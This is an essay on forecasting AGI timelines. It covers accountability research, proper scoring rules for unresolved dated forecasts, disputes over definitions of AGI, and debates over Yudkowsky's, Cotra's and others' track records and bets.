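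Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) studied whether people were happy with what they had chosen. According to Mind Hacks' *When giving reasons leads to worse decisions* (2013), students who had explained their preferences among posters realised, once the posters were on their walls, that they had liked the art posters better all along. The suggested explanation is that people list the reasons that come to mind most easily and then adopt an opinion to match, even if something else caused their original feeling.

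The same thing could happen to a forecaster. Computing power is easy to graph, so a person who has to justify a date may give it more weight than they otherwise would and neglect a well-founded hunch about how much is still missing. Yudkowsky made a similar criticism of Cotra's report.

But the comparison with jam is limited, because a feeling about jam is most of what there is to know about whether one likes it, whereas a forecast for 2035 has to be checked against the world. The students also gave no probabilities, so the experiments tested the effect of explaining a judgement, not of quantifying it. According to Mind Hacks, the researchers thought the harm was most likely where people aren't experts, and most of the students had little experience of discussing art. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a later paper on how well people know their own reasons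 for choosing, reports that earlier tests had mixed results and that many have been criticised for their methods.

People usually develop good intuitions by making many judgements and finding out which were right, which is why an experienced doctor's hunch about a patient deserves respect. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so nobody's hunch about the date has been corrected in this way. This lack of feedback counts against Yudkowsky's unstated sense of the timing as much as against Cotra's median.

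### Answering to an audience

A person who publishes a number is also accountable for it. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to justify a judgement reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference, and when it increases them. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who helped lead the Good Judgment Project, later said in Government Executive (2017) that accountability nearly always changes how people decide, but that only carefully designed forms make them more self-critical, and most do not improve judgement.

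Much depends on whether people know their audience's views and whether they have already taken a position. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, predicted that uncommitted people would simply move towards the audience's views if they knew them, and would consider the matter from more sides if they didn't. They predicted that people who had already committed themselves would put most of their effort into defending what they had said. The experiment supported all three predictions.

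AGI forecasters are in a poor position by this standard. They generally know what readers on LessWrong or colleagues at an AI company think, and once they have published a date, they have a position to defend. Both conditions discourage self-criticism. Some forecasters have resisted this pressure. Kokotajlo, for example, has revised his forecasts in both directions. Keeping quiet in public doesn't remove the pressure, because someone who has told friends "soon" for ten years also has a position to defend.

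Accountability has improved probability estimates in some experiments, as Tetlock and Mellers (2011) report in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found no such improvement in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. Forecasting AGI is arguably both highly random and politically charged, and *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally did not help on tasks with either feature and sometimes made people perform worse.

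In its last tournament, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to three groups for ten months and 137 questions. It judged one group on the accuracy of its members' forecasts, one on the quality of their reasoning, and one equally on both. When the organisers averaged the forecasts in each group, the error was about 15% lower for the group judged on accuracy than for the group judged on reasoning. The gap widened as the tournament went on. It was much smaller between individual forecasters, and on one of the two measures of accuracy the organisers found no reliable difference.

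All three groups did better than people who were accountable to nobody, but the organisers hadn't matched that comparison group properly or trained it.

People judged on their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. Other forecasters changed their estimates 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 8.2% for explanations by people judged on accuracy. The most convincing writers were not the most accurate forecasters, which partly supports Yudkowsky's complaint about long reports. But readers who changed their estimates moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group the writer came from.

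People will probably judge a published AGI forecast on its reasoning for years before they can judge its accuracy. The forecaster is therefore in the same position as the group that was more persuasive and, if anything, less accurate.

### From months to years

The tournaments tested forecasts over months, with the average forecast made 76 days before the question closed. Precise numbers were about as valuable for the shorter forecasts within that span as for the longer ones, but Friedman and colleagues say their data can't show what happens over several years. The researchers who ran the accountability experiment thought their findings most relevant to uncertain but not hopeless problems, such as forecasting 12 to 24 months ahead. They left open whether judging people on results would work as well with fewer chances to learn from feedback.

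AGI's being a one-off event is less of an obstacle to forecasting it than it seems. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt a unique event can have a probability, while others consider every event unique in some way, depending on what it is compared with. The tournament's forecasters gave informative probabilities for one-off events like Russia's possible annexation of more of Ukraine in 2014.

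Finding a comparison class for AGI is harder. A forecaster can count how often governments fall or missile tests take place, but has to decide whether AGI is more like the aeroplane, the atomic bomb, or a steady improvement in computing. Erdil and Cotra had this kind of disagreement over how far to trust a model based on computing power. Using comparison classes, the technique most clearly associated with accuracy in the tournaments, is therefore one of the hardest to apply to AGI.

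The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold had been selected for their accuracy on shorter-term questions. Their miss suggests that a good record on elections and missile tests may not carry over to AI progress over several years. But one miss proves little, because about one in 43 events with a 2.3% chance should happen.

The largest difference between forecasting tournaments and AGI forecasts is in feedback. Tournament forecasters judged on accuracy received scores about three times a month. Someone who published a 2035 median for AGI this year could wait a decade to learn anything from the event itself, and would then have a single result. Practice with numbers helps least when feedback is this slow and sparse. Predicting nearer events, as the AI Futures Project does, could correct overconfidence about next year's AI systems, but forecasters still wouldn't learn whether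 they are right about how far those systems are from AGI.

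## How is a dated forecast scored before AGI arrives?

Someone who published a probability curve for AGI in 2021 already has a partial score, because the curve gave some probability to AGI not having arrived by now, and on most definitions it hasn't. Usually few points have been at stake so far, so forecasters with very different timelines can go years with similar scores.

### Why the score uses a logarithm

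A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. For example, if forecasters earn points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened, someone who thinks an event is 30% likely would expect 0.58 points for saying so (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and 0.70 for calling it impossible, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

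The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for someone who was certain and right, and negative for everyone else. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of −0.61 for saying 30%, −0.69 for saying 50% and −0.76 for saying 10%. Calling the event impossible risks a score of minus infinity. The squared error that psychologists use in forecasting tournaments is also proper for yes-or-no questions, but the log score is easier to extend to a whole curve of dates.

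The gap between two forecasters' scores is easiest to read in bits, or base-2 logarithms. A one-bit lead means the leader gave twice as much probability to what happened. A reader who thought the two equally likely to be right beforehand should now favour the leader two to one.

### Scoring an event that hasn't happened

Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem when a study ends with some patients still alive, because they know only that these patients will die later. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) examines how to score predictions of survival time in such cases. If the event has happened, the log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to that moment. If it hasn't, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the event not having happened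 yet.

A dated forecast can be scored before AGI arrives by treating it as a list of probabilities, one for each date up to a cut-off and one for everything later. The ordinary log score works on this list as it would on any other, which is why this rule has been proved proper, provided that the cut-off date is independent of when AGI arrives.

The shape of a forecast's probability curve beyond the cut-off doesn't affect its score. If two people each gave 5% to AGI by the end of 2026 and it hasn't arrived by then, they will have the same score, even if one has a median of 2045 and the other a median of 2145.

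Several popular alternatives are not proper, and one of them, the survival-CRPS, would reward absurd AGI forecasts. This version of a standard score for curves penalizes probability that the forecaster placed too early and, if the event has happened, probability placed too late. Suppose everyone knows that scoring will take place at the end of 2026. A forecaster could move all the probability they had assigned to later dates to the last moment of December. This would add no penalty if AGI hadn't come, and would reduce the penalty if it had. The best strategy would therefore be to forecast that AGI is certain to arrive by the end of the year, whatever the forecaster believes. In an example that Rindt and colleagues built around this flaw, a false distribution scored 1.65 and the true one 3.88, where lower is better. The log score ranked the true distribution ahead of the false one.

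Forecasters can meet the condition about the cut-off by scoring on dates fixed in advance, such as every 31 December. Choosing a date or stopping the scoring because AGI suddenly looks close would break that condition.

### Two forecasters from 2021

Suppose that in 2021 forecaster A gave a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2026, including 7% for 2026. Forecaster B gave 5%, including 1% for 2026. The table shows their log scores, using natural logarithms, and the gap between them in bits.

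| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2026 | ln 0.75 = −0.29 | ln 0.95 = −0.05 | B leads by 0.34 bits |
| AGI arrives in 2026 | ln 0.07 = −2.66 | ln 0.01 = −4.61 | A leads by 2.8 bits |

Five years without AGI would put B about a third of a bit ahead of A. A reader who began by thinking A and B equally likely to be right would then favour B by only 56% to 44%. If AGI had come in 2026, the same reader would favour A by 88% to 12%.

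The 2.8 bits include the ground A lost before AGI arrived. At the end of 2025, A would have been 0.23 bits behind B, because A had given 18% to the years 2022 to 2025 and B only 4%. A would then have gained about 3 bits on B when AGI arrived the next year.

The gap between two forecasters' scores therefore changes slowly in years without AGI and sharply when AGI arrives. Suppose one forecaster always gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the coming year, and another always gives 1%. The second gains 0.06 bits on the first in each year without AGI, but the first gains 2.3 bits on the second if AGI arrives. The second would need 39 years without AGI to build a lead that an arrival would cancel.

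A third person who declined to give any probability in 2021 has no score in either row of the table. They avoided the loss of a third of a bit that A took by expecting AGI too soon, but they could not have gained the 2.8 bits. Comparisons of forecasters have to leave this person out rather than record a zero, because zero is the log score of someone who was certain and right.

### How little a median tells

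Published curves score much like A's and B's. Kokotajlo gives a 27% chance of AI as good as top human experts by the end of 2028, while a forecast spread evenly over the century gives 4%. If no such AI arrives by then, Kokotajlo will score 0.4 bits worse than the even forecast, and if it does, he will score 2.8 bits better. Ord's wider curve gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years. If none arrives in that time, he will score only 0.3 bits worse than someone who had ruled it out.

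Wide curves lose little in each year without AGI, but they score worse than a well-placed narrow curve when it arrives. The even spread gives each year a little over 1%, so a forecaster who had given the right year 10% would beat it by about 3 bits. Narrow curves lose heavily if the predicted years pass without AGI. Amodei said that powerful AI would "almost certainly" arrive by 2030. If he meant 95% and 2030 ends without it, he would be 4.3 bits behind someone who had ruled it out. The loss would be 3.3 bits if he meant 90% and 6.6 if he meant 99%. He gave no number, so the penalty depends on how the reader interprets "almost certainly".

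Forecasters with very different medians can score almost the same, even after AGI arrives. In a 2025 LessWrong dispute about Yudkowsky's record, a friend of Cotra's estimated how badly she would have done if AGI came before 2036. Her 2020 report had a median of about 2050 and gave roughly 15% to AGI before 2036, with perhaps 10 percentage points of that falling between 2025 and 2036. The friend guessed that some people with shorter timelines might have given that period 40%. If AGI does arrive then, they would beat her by "a couple bits", since 40% is four times 10%. The friend added that some of them had also put a good deal of probability on AGI before 2025, which would shrink their lead.

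Two bits of evidence would move an undecided reader to 80% in favour of the shorter timeline. That is much weaker evidence than a reader might expect after hearing that one side said 2050 and the other said 2030. On the same figures, if 2036 comes without AGI, Cotra would lead by about 0.6 bits. The estimate depends on the 40% figure, which is a guess about what other people might have said, since few of them had written a number down.

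Even a large lead in score would be weak evidence of a forecaster's calibration, because AGI's arrival will be only one result. If an event really is 70% likely, a forecaster who says 70% scores on average only 0.03 bits higher than one who says 60%, so a three-bit lead takes about a hundred such questions.

Forecasts of nearer milestones can be scored sooner. When AI reached Olympiad gold in 2025, someone who had given that a 20% chance would have scored 3.1 bits more than the superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%. That is more than A could gain on B if AGI arrived in 2026. Such questions also tend to be easier to settle. The Olympiad, for example, has marks and a published threshold for gold.

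### When people disagree about whether it has happened

Scoring a forecast this way requires people to agree on whether AGI has arrived. In February 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that it had. As Johnson describes the argument, they set out three levels of evidence. The lowest is passing as human in conversation, the middle includes gold-medal Olympiad performance and solving PhD-level problems in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that the best language models had reached the middle level and that most people don't reach the highest.

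Forecaster A gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive before the end of 2026, and forecaster B gave 5%. AGI did arrive by then on a looser definition, and A scores 2.3 bits better than B. On a stricter definition it did not, and B scores a third of a bit better. The ranking depends on the definition, so even precise probabilities can't show who forecast better unless the forecasters said what they meant by AGI.

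Metaculus writes detailed rules for deciding whether AGI has arrived. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* lists the rules for the site's main AGI question as of March 2026. One AI system has to pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges question it and human participants and try to tell which is the machine. It also has to average 90% on a large set of exam-style questions and assemble a complicated model car, such as a 1:8 scale Ferrari, using a robot body and written instructions. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* showed a combined estimate of April 2030 in early December 2026. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, think physical skills should not be a requirement, and point to the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. The model car requirement alone could therefore make the arrival dates under the two definitions differ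 by years.

Detailed rules can still be unclear. According to *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 forum post, the Metaculus question once had major ambiguities that might have made it impossible to resolve, and the forecaster Matthew Barnett proposed fixes. *Barnettian AGI*, a post that collects definitions, used wording from one of Barnett's Metaculus questions, but he commented that this version was out of date and that he had written a new question he considered clearer and more thorough.

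Metaculus's *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test* (2022) covers only the Turing test. Barnett specified that the test must last at least two hours and that the judges must be experts in how current AI systems fail. At least half of them must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human participants. These details matter because AI has already passed weaker tests. Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Barnett's rules let Metaculus's administrators decide whether a test was well designed. This makes the question more likely to be resolved, but forecasters must then predict the administrators' decision as well as the technology.

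Some forecasts never get a score. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) asked when a long-running Turing test competition would give that award to an AI. Its five forecasters had a median of July 2031. The question closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous", so none of the forecasts was judged right or wrong. Another Metaculus question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), asks for a Turing test of the kind that would win the same medal. Its closing date is 2200, and it was still open in October 2025.

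Abandoning a question hurts some forecasters more than others. Suppose the people running a question record each year without AGI but cancel the question if anyone disputes that AGI has arrived. A would lose a third of a bit if AGI didn't arrive and gain nothing if it did. The highest-scoring forecast would be a 0% chance of AGI, whatever the forecaster believes. This violates the condition in Rindt and colleagues' proof, because when scoring stops now depends on when AGI arrives. Disputes about definitions are most likely when AI is close to the threshold, so a vague definition hurts people with short timelines most.

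According to the forum post, several people in effective altruism have said that none of this matters because AGI will be so dramatic that everyone will know. The post calls this wild overconfidence, and the argument over the *Nature* article supports that criticism. One critic objected that the article compares humans and language models only by their outputs, although engineers designed the models and know the principles they run on. Someone who holds that view may not accept any further test result as proof of AGI. But people who expect a dramatic event have a better case if they are forecasting AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which was Cotra's definition in 2020. Economic statistics would eventually show a change of that size, though perhaps not until years after the date forecasters were trying to predict.

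## Does declining to name a date keep a view from being judged?

Someone who gives no probability for AGI gets no score, but other people still judge that person's foresight by working out what probabilities might lie behind their bets, plans and loose remarks. These implied forecasts depend heavily on who works them out. The best-documented case is Yudkowsky, who has declined to name a date, criticised people who named one, and said that events have supported his views. In 2022 and again in 2025, forecasters and AI researchers argued about whether he could fairly do all three.

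### The recession pundit

In May 2022 a forecaster who writes as Jotto999 posted *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* on LessWrong. The post compares Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says nobody can know when, and takes credit every time the market falls. Because the warning has no date, a rising market never contradicts it.

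Jotto999 set four requirements for a track record. Forecasters must state their predictions before the event, word them clearly enough that people agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck and cherry-picking. Jotto999 argued that Yudkowsky had no record by that standard, yet was mocking people who were building one.

The mockery concerned Metaculus, whose combined estimate for the arrival of a weak form of general AI became about five years sooner in April 2022. It moved closer by a similar amount in May, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could hold a conversation and play video games. Yudkowsky wrote that a slightly better reasoner spends life watching others update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and that Gato had not changed his own view, which he didn't state. Jotto999 pointed out that Yudkowsky could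 have shown his view by dragging a few sliders on the question's page.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments. In April he had asked what Metaculus users would expect their own forecast to be in three years. He considered this an implicit prediction that the forecast would move earlier again, and when it did so within a month, he claimed "a successful advance prediction". Eli Tyre replied that if the forecast had not moved for three years, Yudkowsky could have said that he was only asking a question.

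A commenter called artifex added that the prediction was too easy to earn much credit. The estimate for general AI was so volatile that artifex saw an 80% chance of it moving five years earlier at some point in the next three years. It was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 that September and March 2038 some time later, so it moved by at least five years in each direction. An estimate that volatile will nearly always move earlier at some point.

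David Johnston, one of the forecasters Yudkowsky was criticising, explained why he had moved his estimate from 2034 to 2026. He had mainly doubted whether anybody would bother to build one system that handled both language and games, since he thought researchers might reach the necessary abilities long before they combined them. Gato removed that doubt. Johnston's revision was mostly about how Metaculus had worded the question, but an outsider could easily have thought he had been slow to see AI coming.

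### What his defenders and critics agreed on

Kokotajlo thought Jotto999 had overstated the charge. The opening lines led him to expect that Yudkowsky had claimed a great forecasting record, but the remarks that followed were more modest. Jotto999 accepted this and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato, which combined components other researchers had already published, so the Metaculus forecast should have moved sooner.

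Kokotajlo did not think this gave Yudkowsky a track record, though, and he said the same of himself. He believed his own AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but he thought people unfamiliar with the field could reasonably defer to Metaculus instead of either of them. Even if Yudkowsky was right, his refusal to publish a probability curve left strangers with no reason to believe him. Kokotajlo was not much better off in 2022, because the AGI questions he had answered would take years to resolve.

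Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, examined Yudkowsky's claim that he came off better than the economist Robin Hanson in their 2008 debate about how AI would develop. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky had been closer on the overall pace of AI, where Hanson's method pointed to roughly 300 years. He also thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good for expecting progress to come more from general methods than from specialised engineering.

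But Yudkowsky had also pictured a small team whose AI would improve itself and quickly overpower the rest of the world. By 2022 the leading projects were spending billions of dollars, and Christiano thought nine people taking over the world with AI looked, if anything, even less likely than it had in 2008. Habryka disagreed, recalling that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2 and perhaps 60 when it released GPT-3. Ten months later another commenter, Zack Davis, counted almost 300 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka called this counterevidence and said he had been moving away from his view, though he still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the frontier.

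People can judge a claim that has no date, but it takes a long time, and they first have to agree on what would count against it. Christiano found the exchange fairly unproductive and thought it supported Jotto999's demand for real predictions. An undated claim is easier to judge when it puts two events in order. Hanson had said that AI able to use CYC, a database of facts entered by hand, should be feasible well before AI that could learn from ordinary human writing. Davis noted that language models had clearly refuted this, although Hanson had named no year for either.

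adamShimi, one of two commenters who offered reasons for Yudkowsky to stay silent, suggested that a person's understanding might support broad claims but not a single probability curve. Publishing one curve would then be like picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it the solution. Jotto999 answered that anybody that uncertain can publish a very wide curve. Yudkowsky had given much the same advice in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

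The other reason came from a commenter called lc, who argued that a prominent campaigner can only lose by giving a date. If the date is right, everyone will be dead. If it is wrong, opponents will use it to call the campaigner a crank, and nobody will listen when AGI arrives five years later. The commenter swarriner replied that Yudkowsky's name was already synonymous with predictions of doom, so being vague about the year did little to protect his reputation. This is persuasive in Yudkowsky's case, but a less famous researcher or a civil servant has more to lose from a failed date.

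Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, said Yudkowsky deserved no public credit for predicting the Metaculus error, since he had not clearly stated it before the first change or said how large he thought it was. But Yudkowsky had written in 2021 that his median seemed to be well before 2050, and Metaculus had since moved from 2052 to 2035. Bensinger thought this justified a small shift in Yudkowsky's favour. That seems about right, since Yudkowsky had predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

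The four requirements are also stricter than they look, because almost nobody who discusses AGI meets them. David Manheim, who reviewed the post for LessWrong a year later, called its point important but thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky, because few people in that community had a significant forecasting record. Even forecasters who publish probability curves for AGI can meet the fourth requirement only by predicting nearer events, which Yudkowsky could also do.

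### The dates from before he stopped

Yudkowsky made a few dated predictions before he gave up making them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects some of them. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he thought that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass human level between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010.

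The second prediction has a range and a most likely date, and it failed. Garfinkel concluded that Yudkowsky had at best a fairly mixed record and tended to hold dramatic views too confidently. He therefore saw little reason to trust Yudkowsky's near-certainty of an AI catastrophe more than the estimates of other people who had thought hard about the subject.

Garfinkel warned that he had deliberately picked bad predictions by Yudkowsky and that a fuller survey would look better. He also admitted that it might be unfair to bring up a forecast Yudkowsky wrote at twenty, but he considered it informative because its confident prediction of imminent doom from a new technology closely resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI. One critic objected that judging people this way favours those who stay quiet and say fewer useful things.

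The objection is fair to Yudkowsky in 2001, when most people with opinions about AI published no dates, but it counts against his later practice of not naming them. His list of dated predictions is short and old because he stopped adding to it, so critics have to judge him by predictions he has long since disowned. If his judgement has improved, as he believes, two decades of dated forecasts would have shown it and would by now outweigh the early misses.

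### "Nuts in retrospect"

The dispute resumed in 2025, after Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research posted *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*. He argued that people who seek cheap safety measures at AI companies spend their time talking to well-informed staff who notice bad arguments, whereas people who campaign for radical change mostly address people who know little about AI. Yudkowsky asked in the comments how, in that case, the "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had arrived at a median of 2050, which he called "nuts in retrospect". He suggested they had been drawn to views that sounded reasonable to the people around them.

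Shlegeris replied that it was "bad manners" to criticise other people for making clear predictions when Yudkowsky had made none publicly. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because Yudkowsky's 2021 remark about a median well before 2050 was a prediction. The commenter took it to mean 2045 at the latest, and more likely 2040.

A third commenter accepted 2040 as Yudkowsky's median for the sake of argument. That would put his probability by that date at 50%, compared with roughly 25% in Cotra's report. The commenter called the difference "approximately nothing" by the standards of AI timelines and asked why Yudkowsky didn't consider his own median almost as nuts. The commenter later retracted the question out of irritation but did not withdraw the comparison.

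Forecasts can be compared by log score. If AGI arrives by 2040, someone who gave that 50% will be one bit ahead of someone who gave it 25%, enough for an undecided reader to favour the first forecaster by two to one. If it doesn't, the second forecaster will lead by about 0.6 bits. Randall, who has defended Cotra's report on LessWrong, described 2050 as "a median with wide error bars, not a schedule". He added that the most likely year on her curve for when someone could afford to train such an AI was 2040, the same year as the median that the commenter attributed to Yudkowsky.

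The comparison works less well if AGI arrives much sooner, as many forecasters now expect. Cotra's report gave little probability to the 2020s. Yudkowsky may have given them a lot, but a median well before 2050 is compatible with either a 50% or a 5% chance of AGI before 2030. If AGI arrives in 2028, readers will know that he was right to expect it sooner than she did, but they won't be able to calculate how much better his forecast was.

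The word "retrospect" drew a separate objection. A commenter who had thought about these questions before 2020, and had not found the answers obvious, said that obviousness in hindsight was not acceptable evidence. People who had made a gradable prediction deserved credit for it, but no extra credit for saying afterwards that the answer had been obvious, because they would say so whether the question had been easy or they had happened to get a hard one right. The commenter also feared that such remarks lead onlookers who had made no prediction to remember having known all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

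John Wentworth defended Yudkowsky by arguing that he was criticizing the reasoning behind the date. Suppose mathematicians accept a proof, and years later a counterexample leads them to find a faulty step that a careful reader could have spotted on the first day. The counterexample made them look, but the mistake was in their reasoning and didn't come from missing evidence. Wentworth thought Yudkowsky was making the same kind of point about Cotra's report and asking why people hadn't seen the fault.

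This defence is partly right. Yudkowsky attacked the method in 2021, when its answer still looked respectable, so his criticism was a real prediction and hindsight bias doesn't undermine it. As another commenter put it, somebody who says in advance that an idea is obviously false should gain more credit when it fails, and lose more when it succeeds, than somebody who merely doubts it.

Whether the prediction came true is less clear. Mathematicians can identify a faulty step and agree on it, but people still disagree about what went wrong in Cotra's report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander mainly blames one input. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but later measurements put the gain at about 200%. When John Crox entered recent measurements into a 2023 successor to her model, it gave AGI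 in 2030. On this account, the method was fairly sound but one input was wrong, and Cotra had openly acknowledged that it was the least researched of her main inputs.

Alexander credits Yudkowsky with getting the direction right. Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050, either because current methods would pay off early or because researchers would find a new paradigm first, and Alexander thinks the former is happening. He sees no new paradigm so far, and considers test-time compute, which lets a model use more computation while it answers a question, too small a change to qualify. A LessWrong reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, insists that test-time compute is exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky meant. The two writers roughly agree on what happened to AI but disagree about whether it fulfilled Yudkowsky's prediction. Yudkowsky never specified what would count as a new paradigm,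 so the record can't settle the disagreement.

### Open Philanthropy's turn

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky said he believed that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists in Oxford had held bad timelines, based on bad reasoning, and that these had controlled funding. He asked insiders to prove him wrong, but would count only dissent from before ChatGPT that had power over substantial grants or over what the foundation promoted. He would not accept as a defense that they had conceded a 10% chance of AGI by 2036.

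A commenter called titotal answered that nobody could yet call the timelines bad, because AGI hadn't arrived. Matthew Barnett made the same point using Cotra's definition. She had forecast AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, to 20–30% a year, and Barnett still considered a median of around 2050 reasonable for that. His own was 2045. They are right that the date itself can't be judged yet, but Cotra has moved her forecast much earlier since 2020 and no longer holds her old median.

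Ord answered the charge about Oxford with previously unpublished figures. In 2017 he had asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with a group median of 2034. Ord thinks that has held up well, and it is far closer to current forecasts than Cotra's 2050.

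If the group had published those curves in 2017, Yudkowsky could hardly have made the accusation. Keeping them private protected the group from being judged wrong, but for eight years it also prevented them from getting credit for being right. Their figures are still weaker evidence than a published forecast would be, because Ord chose to report them after they had started to look good. If the group's median had been 2070, he might not have mentioned it.

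### Working out a date from bets and remarks

Yudkowsky's clearest public statement about timing since 2021 is his 2024 remark to the *Guardian* that the remaining time looked "more like five years than 50". beSpacific's *Humanity's remaining timeline?* reprints the passage, in which the journalist explains that "remaining timeline" means the time until machines end everything. This is a different event from AGI, so two people who both expected AGI within three years would give very different answers if one expected catastrophe to follow at once and the other expected it ten years later.

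The words also fit a wide range of numbers. Anything under about 27 years is closer to five than to 50 by subtraction, and anything under about 16 years is closer by ratio, which is how people often think about long waits. Yudkowsky narrowed the range by adding that it could be two years or ten, but he gave no probability for either.

A scorer can still judge Yudkowsky's view roughly. It would count against him if humanity is safe in 2034, when the ten years will have passed. The size of the penalty depends on how his words are read, as with Amodei's "almost certainly". Compared with somebody who had ruled out a catastrophe, he would lose 3.3 bits if he had meant a 90% chance of the end by then, but only 2 bits if he had meant 75%. If he was only listing possibilities, he might lose very little. The two years have already passed, but a scorer can learn almost nothing from that, because "could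 be" commits him to hardly any probability.

Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan is more specific, with a firm date and stated odds. They bet $100, adjusted for inflation, at even odds on whether the world would end by 1 January 2030. Someone who bets on an event at even odds normally thinks it is at least 50% likely. Astral Codex Ten describes the bet as 50-50 odds on 2030 but adds that Yudkowsky did not offer them entirely seriously.

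The odds in a bet on the end of the world are a poor guide to the bettors' beliefs, because nobody can collect afterwards. The sceptic has to pay at the start, and the pessimist repays double if the world survives, which makes the bet close to a loan for the pessimist. A pessimist who values a 2030 dollar as highly as a dollar today breaks even if the chance of doom is 50%. The break-even chance falls to 29% if they value the 2030 dollar at 70 cents, and to zero at 50 cents. A commenter under *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* who looked into the bet concluded that nothing about confidence can be inferred from such odds and that the two men were probably betting for fun.

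If the world survives until 2030, Caplan will win his bet with Yudkowsky, who will have another loss on his public record. In 2022 a registry of bets listed Yudkowsky with two losses and no wins. One bet was at even odds. In the other he staked 1 against the writer Gwern's 20, which makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above about 5%. A person who makes such a bet expects to lose it nearly every time, so a count of wins and losses is not very informative without the odds.

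Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano on the International Mathematical Olympiad is the one that scorers can use. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky scored one bit better. If AI had failed, Christiano would have scored 0.13 bits better. Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by 2.8 bits and Christiano beat them by 1.8, so Christiano shared most of Yudkowsky's lead over them.

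This bet meets three of Jotto999's requirements, since it came before the event, had a fairly clear outcome and used probabilities. It falls short on the fourth because it is a single question, and Christiano expected the result to be "mostly noise". It also gives little direct evidence about AGI. Yudkowsky put 84% against the medal, so the outcome surprised him too, though less than it surprised the others. A scorer may conclude that he was somewhat better than Christiano at anticipating progress in mathematics, but can't derive a year for AGI from that.

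Christiano said that he had offered several other bets on more central questions and that agreeing on even one had been hard. He saw two reasons for people to avoid betting. Opponents can use a lost bet against someone, which hurts more than gloating about a win helps. Anyone who agrees to terms quickly has also probably overlooked something the other side knows. These reasons apply to everybody, so having made few bets is not by itself a sign of evasion.

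Some readers have combined such hints into a full forecast. One LessWrong commenter started with the 2021 median and added a December 2022 remark in which Yudkowsky guessed that a child conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. The commenter also used a 2023 essay about parents who feared that their young daughter wouldn't grow up, and Yudkowsky's bets of up to 40% on the prediction market Manifold that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030. The resulting median was 2029, with wide uncertainty on both sides.

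The commenter who read only the 2021 remark got about 2040. Some of the eleven-year gap may reflect a real change in Yudkowsky's view after ChatGPT, but some comes from the method. "A fair chance" could mean 30% or 60%. The Manifold bets have the same defect as the bet with Caplan, since anyone who wins by betting on extinction won't be alive to collect. All the later statements are about survival, so a reader has to guess how soon after AGI Yudkowsky expects extinction. He could reject either median without contradicting anything he has said.

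### What a refusal covers

Declining to name a date protects a forecaster's views on timing better than his other views. AGI arriving in 2029, 2036 or 2044 would fit what Yudkowsky has published about timing, and even 2055 would only fall in the less likely half of the probability curve his statements imply. No single outcome could show that he was badly wrong about the year or impressively right.

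Declining to name a date gives much less protection to a claim that somebody else's date is too late. Anyone who says that a median of 2050 should be earlier has put more than half their probability before 2050, whether or not they write it down. Yudkowsky accepted this in 2021, and most of the evidence since then has supported him. His predictions about nearer events can also be judged. Within a few years, readers could fault him for his guess about the GPT design levelling off and credit him for his Olympiad prediction.

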